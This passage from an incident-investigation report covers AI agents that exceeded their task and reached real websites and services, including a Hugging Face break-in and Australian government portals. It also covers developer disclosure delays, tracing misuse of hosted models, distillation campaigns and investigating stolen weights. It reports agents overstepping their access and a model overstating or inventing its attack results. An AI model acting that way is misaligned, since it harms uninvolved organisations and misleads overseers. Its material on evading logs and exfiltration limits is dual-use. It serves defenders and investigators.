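It would have been hard to predict that the security company was affected, because Claude had not targeted it and had no information that it existed. Investigators who examined only the systems Claude was trying to reach would have missed it, just as tracing the route of the anthrax letters did not identify two of the four patients at Brentwood. Investigators had to follow what Claude had published and find out who had run it.

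### Faults shared with outside testers

OpenAI separately disclosed two incidents in tests run by other organisations. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı* reports the company's account. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an OpenAI model was allowed to use the internet but interacted with some real services outside its task while trying to reach its simulated target. A reviewer looking for runs with unauthorised internet access would have missed this incident because the access was allowed.

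Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's three incidents, ran the other test. A configuration error had again given a model internet access, and the simulated target had the same domain name as a real website. The model mistook the website for part of the test and exploited a basic weakness in it. One of Anthropic's incidents began in much the same way, with an invented company whose name matched a real company's web address.

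An AI developer that traces an incident to an outside tester should tell the tester quickly and look for its other clients, so that they can check their own runs. Epidemiologists do the same when they link two outbreaks to one supplier. A tester that works for several developers may notice a repeated fault when each developer sees only one strange result. Anthropic informed Irregular, an outside tester, on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation.

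### How long the affected organisations waited

| Case | When agents gained access | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | By 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |
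| New South Wales website | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review |

According to Mediafax, OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare access and another 30 to tell the Australian government. OpenAI disclosed the New South Wales case publicly on 2 October, saying that agents had seen historical, non-public data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying the Guardian, describes the site involved as the sixth Australian government website to receive a notice. The case raised the number of those sites with known unauthorised access from one to at least two.

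The Guardian attributed the gap between the two Australian disclosures to the amount of data OpenAI had to search. That reasonably explains a delay in finding a case, but not why OpenAI waited 30 days to disclose the Medicare case after finding it. The company may have needed time to work out what the agent had reached. In the New South Wales case, however, it did this in 48 hours, after the Australian prime minister had made the Medicare case public.

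Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. An organisation that keeps detailed access logs for 30 days, as Microsoft normally did in 2023, would already have deleted the relevant entries if it was warned on 10 September about access on 18 June. It would then have to rely on the developer's account. The developer could avoid this by sending a short early warning to preserve logs, even if it was not yet sure what had happened.

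Criticism of OpenAI began soon after its first statement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail about the Hugging Face break-in. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after finishing its review, and did so on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure. That seems reasonable for a detailed report that included the company's own missed warnings, especially since OpenAI had told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it found it.

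OpenAI's handling of the German wiki incident is harder to defend. Nolan (2026) writes that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. Fortune expected concern to grow about whether companies oversee their agents properly, especially when outside researchers uncover the full scale of the problem.

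In a reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question and described it in research publications. When misalignment led to a security breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI followed its usual security procedure and told the public the next day. This may well explain why it handled the two cases differently. But the wiki's operators had to deal with the agents' posts whether OpenAI called the matter research or security, so that label is not a reliable way to identify affected organisations.

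The wiki shows that OpenAI failed to disclose the incident, but it is weak evidence about how well the company searches. Employees already knew about the incident, so OpenAI's records or monitoring had worked well enough to reveal it. To judge OpenAI's search, outsiders would need to know how many of the sites they found were new to the company.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI brought in several outside organisations, but none of their published roles included a full check of its list of victims. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate the technical findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Such an arrangement can allow a company to keep expert findings confidential, as 23andMe did with its forensic report. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed how the models had behaved.

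In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood audit and gave them only one week of data. The office also said that researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which suggested a broader operation than OpenAI had acknowledged. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to study the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in, and one week of data was enough to cover that incident. But no single week could include both the break-in and the Medicare access on 18 June, so the audit can't confirm that OpenAI has identified everyone its agents affected.

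Researchers outside the company can see activity on websites but cannot always tell for certain whose agents were responsible. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a crude attack on a page of the US Education Department's civil rights office but failed. It also found unusual activity on other government sites, including those of the Justice and Commerce departments and several states, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax. OpenAI could compare that activity with its own logs.

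Outside findings like these could also be used as the second list in a capture-recapture check on OpenAI's search. OpenAI withholds most organisations' names, and Gândul reports that several had asked for confidentiality, but the company could publish the number of organisations on both lists without naming any of them.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols include a secure place to work on OpenAI's premises, talks with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. With that access, assessors could test the first-stage AI filter by planting artificial incidents among the 50 petabytes of records and publishing the share it catches.

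## What platform logs can show when customers misuse a hosted model

When a customer misuses a hosted model, the developer sees only the part of the operation that passed through the model, whereas a developer investigating its own agents can read every command they ran. The logs might show a customer asking for help breaking into a named company, but not whether the attempt worked or who the customer was. Investigators have to find the other accounts that the same people used, then work out from the conversations who the targets were.

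### From one account to a cluster

An investigation usually starts from one suspicious account, called the seed. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders can also supply a seed. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

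Investigators can then work outwards in four steps:

1. Search billing and sign-up records for the seed's payment card, phone number or style of email address.
2. Search connection records for the internet addresses that the seed used.
3. Look for accounts that send similar prompts at similar times.
4. Read the conversations in the resulting cluster for the names of companies, people or systems that the users were targeting.

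Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes links between accounts in a case of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Accounts working for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. Anthropic then used details attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company.

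Each new link finds more of a campaign but also brings in more people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose a campaign uses 20 accounts and investigators have found one. With invented numbers, the cluster might grow like this:

| Link added | Accounts in cluster | Campaign accounts found | Unrelated accounts | Share of new accounts that belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
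| Same payment card | 7 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| Same internet address | 57 | 14 | 43 | 16% |
| Similar prompts and timing | 207 | 18 | 189 | 3% |

The unrelated account in the second row belongs to the rightful owner of a stolen card. The internet address belongs to a commercial proxy, which relays its customers' traffic, so most of the accounts added by searching for that address belong to the proxy's other customers. The similar prompts come from a public security-testing tool with many legitimate users. Two campaign accounts are still missing because they used another card, another proxy and different prompts.

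In the earlier example, suspending an account required a 20% chance that it was affected. A shared card meets that threshold here, but a shared address or a similar prompt does not. Investigators should look into accounts linked only by an address or a prompt without suspending them.

Requiring two links removes most of the false matches. Suppose nine of the 50 accounts added by the internet address also send similar prompts, and seven of those nine belong to the campaign. Adding those nine to the first seven gives a cluster of 16 accounts, 13 from the campaign and three unrelated. Matching on the address alone would have included 43 unrelated accounts and found only one more campaign account.

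Shared networks cause the same problem in practice. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Later that year, it found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing the whole pool to Alibaba would have overcounted Alibaba's requests.

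One account can also have many users. Anthropic traced a suspicious account's logins to proxies also used by a banned group of accounts. The account was a reseller's relay, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. For an account like this, the case definition should apply to each session, since most of the users had no part in the grant application.

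Sometimes the account's owner is a victim. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a customer's API key, a password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense, and used it to run attacks for roughly three weeks. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's requests with the owners' own. Banning every account in the cluster would also cut off these owners. The provider should instead cancel each stolen key, tell its owner and count the owner among those affected.

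Banning some accounts can reveal others run by the same customer. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Investigators could record which accounts become busy just after a ban and treat the timing as further evidence that they are connected to the banned ones, though some will have become busy by coincidence.

### GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

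In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The operators split their attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic noticed the operation only because it went on for so long.

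Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It identified roughly 30 targets and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which doesn't show how many of the 30 it notified, or whether it notified targets the group had failed to break into.

Anthropic had good reason to tell all the targets. If "a handful" means about five, then about one target in six (17%) had an intruder, well above the 2% threshold for sending a warning in the earlier example.

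Investigators can't tell from transcripts alone which targets the group entered. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so counting every reported success would have included organisations the group never entered. Investigators could also have missed victims, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to targets over to other teams, whose later work may not appear in Anthropic's logs. A target can often find out whether the group got in by comparing the dates and network addresses in the provider's records with those in its own.

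Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report listed no indicators, such as the intruders' internet addresses. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that intrusion reports usually include such evidence. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public.

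Private sharing helps organisations that have an agreement. A chemical manufacturer that had no agreement and that Anthropic hadn't identified as a target would have had nothing to search for. But Anthropic's September 2026 report lists domains and network addresses for several campaigns, which anyone can check for.

That report also gives a clearer count for the hacktivist who used stolen keys. Anthropic found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted. For a Russian espionage group, the report counts more than 20 organisations that appeared in the group's plans, scouting or live operations. It reports that the group took email records from at least eight organisations and compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi, but it gives no total for the organisations breached. Someone deciding whom to warn would need that total, because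 an organisation that appears only in a plan may never have been breached.

Attacks often affect organisations beyond the ones attackers break into. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Those customers' names might never appear in a search for targets, so investigators should ask each breached company whose data it held.

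Some victims appear in the transcripts because they were talking to the model. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these profiles talking to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic could count the people deceived far more directly than it could count GTG-1002's victims. But it would probably need contact details from the studio or the app stores to warn the dating app users.

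Logs are least helpful for counting the people reached by propaganda. Anthropic can see an operator write an article, but not what happens after the operator publishes it. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. Most of those that Anthropic identified drew little observable response, which Anthropic could learn only by looking outside its own records.

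### Distillation: who is affected when someone copies an ability

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven companies and published totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, treating May to July as 92 days:

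| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May–July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

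The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. DeepSeek's July total is about 80 times the total Anthropic gave for it in February. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or both.

The numbers also leave out exchanges that a company got from someone else. SenseTime, another of the seven, used transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Searching for SenseTime's accounts would not find those conversations.

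Distillation takes nothing away from the original model, and many exchanges look harmless individually. Anthropic cites a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. It therefore makes more sense to count each campaign as a case than each exchange.

A developer is affected when somebody copies its model, but it can't measure its loss by counting exchanges. Logs can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not how much another model learned from them. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. An outsider would have to test Qwen to look for signs of this.

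Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Investigators who searched only for dangerous subjects would therefore miss exchanges that contributed to the harm. People harmed with the distilled model also count as affected, but they are as hard to find as people harmed with a stolen model.

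Some other people affected by distillation are much easier to identify. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One customer's requests contained internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi sent Claude sessions that included the names and contact details of hundreds of its users. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. An investigation could count these people individually and list them separately from anyone harmed by the copied ability.

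Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation campaigns against US AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

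Five of the six are also among the seven companies that Anthropic named for campaigns since February. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, would give 7 × 6 ÷ 5, or about eight companies, and the two lists already name eight between them. But the method assumes the lists are independent, and these aren't, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. Other companies could easily be missing from both.

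The agencies also suggest that providers could subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. As The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Customers who lose an account can complain, so secretly altering answers should require stronger evidence than suspending an account does. In the invented example, doing this to all 57 accounts linked by the shared internet address would mislead 43 unrelated customers.

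### Mythos Preview: a limit based on no evidence

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

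The Next Web reports that Anthropic was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. As with Okta's similar wording, how reassuring this is depends on which logs the investigators had. The quoted statement doesn't describe them.

The statement also concerns where the group went, not what it did with the model. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. A demonstration can prove someone has access, but it can't show what the group did over two weeks. Records of the group's prompts could show that, if Anthropic or the contractor kept them.

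Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos in the cases its September report covers, which offers some support. This evidence would be stronger if the report made clear that the search included the contractor's environment. Anthropic also had reason to check its other contractors, since if one handled credentials badly, another might too.

### What the logs leave out

If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days and discovers a misuse campaign on its 90th day, a company targeted only in the first two months won't appear in the remaining conversations. Billing records may last longer, so the provider might still be able to identify the accounts without knowing what they were used for.

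Log retention periods vary by product and contract, so investigators should record which period applied to each account. They should also suspend deletion of an account's logs as soon as they add it to the cluster.

Under zero data retention, a provider may have no stored conversations to preserve. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky research on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid the content of its users' requests by using a zero-retention service, but the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service.

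Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

Resellers and cloud platforms make it harder to tell customers apart. The networks that Anthropic described in February spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the joint advisory, Chinese companies also used third-party aggregators to obscure details about users. A reseller's thousands of customers might look like one large customer to the AI provider. An honest reseller could help separate them, but one that exists to evade the provider's rules has little reason to.

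Many operations also use more than one provider. The dating-app studio used Claude for its automated conversations and other companies' models for short replies and pictures. The biology platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. According to CyberScoop, the joint advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, so no single developer could measure the whole campaign from its own logs.

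*America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together against distillation. Comparing payment details and network addresses would help them find accounts that each had missed. It could also spread mistakes, because if one company wrongly linked a customer to a distillation campaign, that customer might lose access to all three. Companies that receive a shared indicator should check it against their own evidence before banning anyone.

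### The privacy cost of searching conversations

In the widest version of the invented cluster, analysts would read the conversations of 189 unrelated account holders to find 18 campaign accounts. Those conversations may be very private. In the dating-app case, some people disclosed serious illness or acute distress to what they thought was another person. Reading transcripts can also expose people who never used the model. One user whose requests Moonshot forwarded had uploaded data about a person under surveillance, taken from a system with hundreds of cameras.

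A search can be intrusive even when investigators have a good reason to start it. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Some had notable potential for misuse, but most were ordinary civilian science.

The earlier decision rule can also account for the intrusion on innocent customers. Similar prompts added 150 accounts to the cluster, and four of them (2.7%) belonged to the campaign. If finding a campaign account prevents $100,000 of harm, examining one of the 150 is worth about $2,670 on average. An analyst's time might cost only $50, but if the provider puts the harm of intruding on an innocent customer at more than about $2,600, it shouldn't read the account on this evidence alone. It could first check billing and connection records for a second link, then have a classifier pick out the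 relevant conversations so that analysts read only those.

Aggregate methods intrude less. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Such a method could work well for detecting distillation, whose main sign is a huge number of similar requests. It could also reveal a new kind of scam and give investigators a reason to look for a seed account.

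The method would be much less useful for finding GTG-1002's victims. It removes identifying names to protect privacy, so a description of a group of conversations might mention security testing without naming the company under attack. A small campaign could also be grouped with a larger amount of legitimate work, especially if its operators split it into tasks that look ordinary. The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-playing service, so a summary of its conversations might have looked normal too. Investigators would still have to read some identifiable records to find out which accounts were responsible and whom to warn.

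## What storage and network records can show after weights are stolen or leaked

After a theft of weights, the thief runs the model on other machines, so the developer doesn't have the conversations that a provider may have when a customer misuses a hosted model. The developer has to work from records of which files somebody read, through which account, and how much data then left the network.

Investigators have few past thefts to learn from. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The list of known thefts was still short in October 2026, according to Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives'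 China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. The companies can report only the attempts they noticed. Microsoft, for example, may have gone two years without noticing the theft of its signing key.

Several security failures at Anthropic became public in 2026, but none is known to have exposed weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone in March. In April, an outside tip led the company to a few contractors who had obtained an API key and were using its models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's report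 states that nobody took weights. That is plausible because an API key normally gives a user access to the model's answers, not its files.

### How well developers guard their weights

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to a type of attacker. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional criminals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should hold against crime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 against the ordinary operations of capable states. A company needs level 5 to withstand a state that has made it a priority target. RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

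The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither is fully at level 3. Anthropic had already conceded in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

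These ratings are close to an informal estimate from a year and a half earlier. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on level 5 security, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3.

A lack of alarms should not much reassure a developer at level 3 that suspects a state, because an attacker who can get past its defences may also know how to avoid triggering the alarms. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole either company's models. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. Restrictions like these would also leave investigators with fewer people and machines to check.

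### Which checkpoints existed, and who could read them

Investigators need a list of every checkpoint and all its copies before they can say what is missing or what somebody read. They can build this list from the storage catalogue, training logs, backup records and the list of servers that run the model. A three-month training run that saves a checkpoint every day leaves about 90. The last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so somebody who copied one would have most of what the company wanted to protect.

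Storage and network records can easily miss copies. OpenAI's staff overlooked a running checkpoint for six days in July 2026. According to Thiergart, researchers in 2025 still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, which a catalogue of central storage wouldn't cover. An investigator can search for stray copies by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. A hash search finds renamed files but misses those converted to another format, so searching for unexpectedly large files also helps.

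Product names don't reliably show what a weights file contains. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters for dangerous requests, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole the file behind Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, without either product's filters.

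The investigator should next list every person and software account that could read each copy, including the accounts that load the model onto servers. A permissions list shows who has access now, but finding out who had it on the night of the theft takes a log of past changes, because an intruder with administrator powers could have granted an account access in the evening and removed it by morning.

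Administrators and data-centre technicians may be able to get at the weights without permission to read them, because they can reach machines that process the files. Some of them may work for a cloud provider. Including them could expand a list of 50 people to several hundred. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. It also says that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer could let most staff use the model only through an interface that makes copying difficult.

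### Which reads were abnormal

Storage access logs can show which account read a file, when, and from which machine. Cloud storage services often don't record individual reads unless the customer turns that on, so the log may not exist. If it does, it will contain many routine reads of the whole checkpoint, because a server has to read the weights each time it starts running the model.

An investigator can look for reads that don't fit this pattern and need explaining, such as a read of the entire checkpoint by a machine that never loaded the model, or a read by an account that had never accessed the file before. If the unfamiliar account in the opening example was making a backup, there should be a copy at the destination with the same hash as the original. Finding that copy would explain the read, but the team would still have to check whether anyone else had read the backup.

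The person who used an account may not be its owner. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, the firm told Reuters. After a suspicious read of the weights, investigators should preserve the employee's computer and interview the employee as both a possible victim and a possible suspect.

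An AI agent working with an employee's permissions could also have read the weights. Anthropic checks its models' internal use partly through automated reviews after the fact, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says these reviews don't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. So investigators might find an agent's read in the storage logs but no monitoring record that explains it.

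An intruder who controls the storage system may be able to delete the system's log entries. A developer can guard against this by sending each entry immediately to a separate system that storage administrators can't edit. Investigators can also compare the log with other records, such as the storage hardware's own count of data read. If the hardware counted 3 terabytes of reads in one night and the log accounts for only 2, about 1 terabyte of reads is missing from the log. Okta found its overlooked download through a similar mismatch.

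### The volume test

Frontier models are so large that sending one out of a network takes time and produces a lot of outbound traffic. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 million bits per second (100 Mbit/s) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If complete network records show only 40 GB of unexplained outbound traffic, nobody sent a full copy of the model over that network.

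A thief could make the file smaller by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, as people often do to run large models on modest hardware. For a model with a trillion parameters:

| Bits per parameter | Size of a full copy | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Share that fits in 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 44 hours | 2% |
| 8 | 1 TB | 22 hours | 4% |
| 4 | 500 GB | 11 hours | 8% |
| 2 | 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 16% |

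To fit the whole model into 40 GB, a thief would have to store it at about a third of a bit per parameter, far less than people normally use. So even allowing for rounding, the test rules out a usable full copy, but it rules out much less than it may seem to.

First, it covers only the period in the records. Suppose the 40 GB was sent out over 14 days, the company keeps no older network logs, and the intruder had been in the network for 180 days. At the same rate, about 514 GB would have been sent out in total, enough for a full copy of the weights at four bits per parameter. The team can't rule that out unless it finds older records, perhaps at its internet provider.

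The test also depends on which checkpoint the thief wanted. A 40 GB transfer could hold a complete model with 40 billion parameters, or small files that adapt a larger model to a particular task. If the thief already had the larger model from an earlier theft, those small files might be all they still needed. This is another reason to finish the checkpoint list first.

Part of a large model is usually not enough to run it, but it may still be useful. RAND notes that an attacker might infer a model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, from the weights. A thief could also take the rest later or by another route. The team should record the 40 GB as a possible partial copy and find out which parts of the checkpoint the account read.

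Network logs can't show what someone copied to a drive and carried out of the building. A portable drive the size of a phone can hold 1 TB, so investigators also need records of devices connected to each machine, visits to the data centre, and drives that staff replaced or destroyed. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Network logs would miss that kind of physical access too, though the charge doesn't involve weights.

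Ordinary traffic can also hide a theft. If a company sends out 200 TB a day and can predict the total only to within 1%, an extra 2 TB could pass unnoticed. Unusual traffic is much easier to spot on machines that store weights and have little reason to contact the outside world. In July 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described a rule at OpenAI that external connections need approval, and Babel's *FT* reports that the rule is meant to protect model weights. If the rule works, any unapproved connection stands out. But OpenAI's agents repeatedly got onto the internet in 2026 by routes the company hadn't intended, so investigators should check the traffic rather than rely on the rule.

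Many networks record only a sample of their traffic, perhaps one packet (a small unit of data) in every thousand, but that is enough to estimate the size of a large transfer. At 1,500 bytes per packet, 40 GB is about 27 million packets, of which the log would contain about 27,000. An estimate based on that many packets has a random error of only about 1%. Deciding which traffic is unexplained adds much more uncertainty.

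With a physical limit on bandwidth, which RAND suggests as a future protection, the test would work even if the intruder had deleted every log. For example, if the only connection out of the storage network can carry 10 Mbit/s and investigators know that the intruder had access for two days, at most 216 GB could have left. That is less than a full copy of the weights at two bits per parameter.

When the unexplained traffic is about the same size as the checkpoint, as in the opening example, it supports the suspicion of theft but doesn't prove it. A backup would produce the same volume, and encryption may hide what was sent. The destination is more informative than the exact size. If it belongs to the company's usual backup provider, the team can ask the provider what arrived. If it is a rented server that nobody recognises, the team should ask its owner to preserve the disk.

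### Keys, code and fine-tuning data

If the stolen checkpoint was encrypted, the thief can't read it without the decryption key. A key can be as short as 32 bytes, far too small for the volume test to detect. The system that issues keys may log every request, so investigators can look for one that doesn't match a normal use of the model. But servers running the model have the key or the decrypted weights in memory, and an intruder who copied them from there might leave nothing in that log.

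An encrypted copy should still count as a possible case, because the thief may later steal the key or break the encryption. Gupta reports a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it in future. The developer should replace its keys to protect other files, but this won't protect a file the thief already has.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many more people need to know. Thiergart makes a similar point about companies' training secrets, which may be only a couple of lines of code.

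Many more people at a company can have access to its code than to its model weights. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone there who could open the code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The report, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, draws on accounts from five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain its model weights or other critical model details, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

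Hacktron says its researchers reached the shared repository in July. If OpenAI's reply is right, which outsiders can't check, an intruder who reached only that repository did not get the weights from it. Investigators should therefore treat code and weights as separate exposures with different access lists. They should still look for links between the two, because someone who reads a company's code may learn where it stores the weights and which accounts can load them. If they discover a theft of weights, they should re-examine earlier break-ins that seemed to involve only code.

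Companies and intruders may describe the same stolen material differently. Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup, said it broke into Anthropic's systems in late October 2026 and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. According to NDTV, an Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included some business contact details and basic user account records. Both statements can be true, because "included" leaves room for other material, but an investigator would need the Slack access logs to know whether technical secrets were also taken.

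Fine-tuning data, the examples a developer uses to adapt a model after its main training, may identify people the developer can warn. If the examples came from customers' conversations, the dataset's records could provide a list of names when a theft would otherwise have no identifiable victims. Investigators should check who read the dataset even if only the weights are known to have been taken. Those customers may be exposed even if nobody copied the dataset, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and someone with the weights can try to extract those passages without the developer seeing.

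### When a copy becomes public

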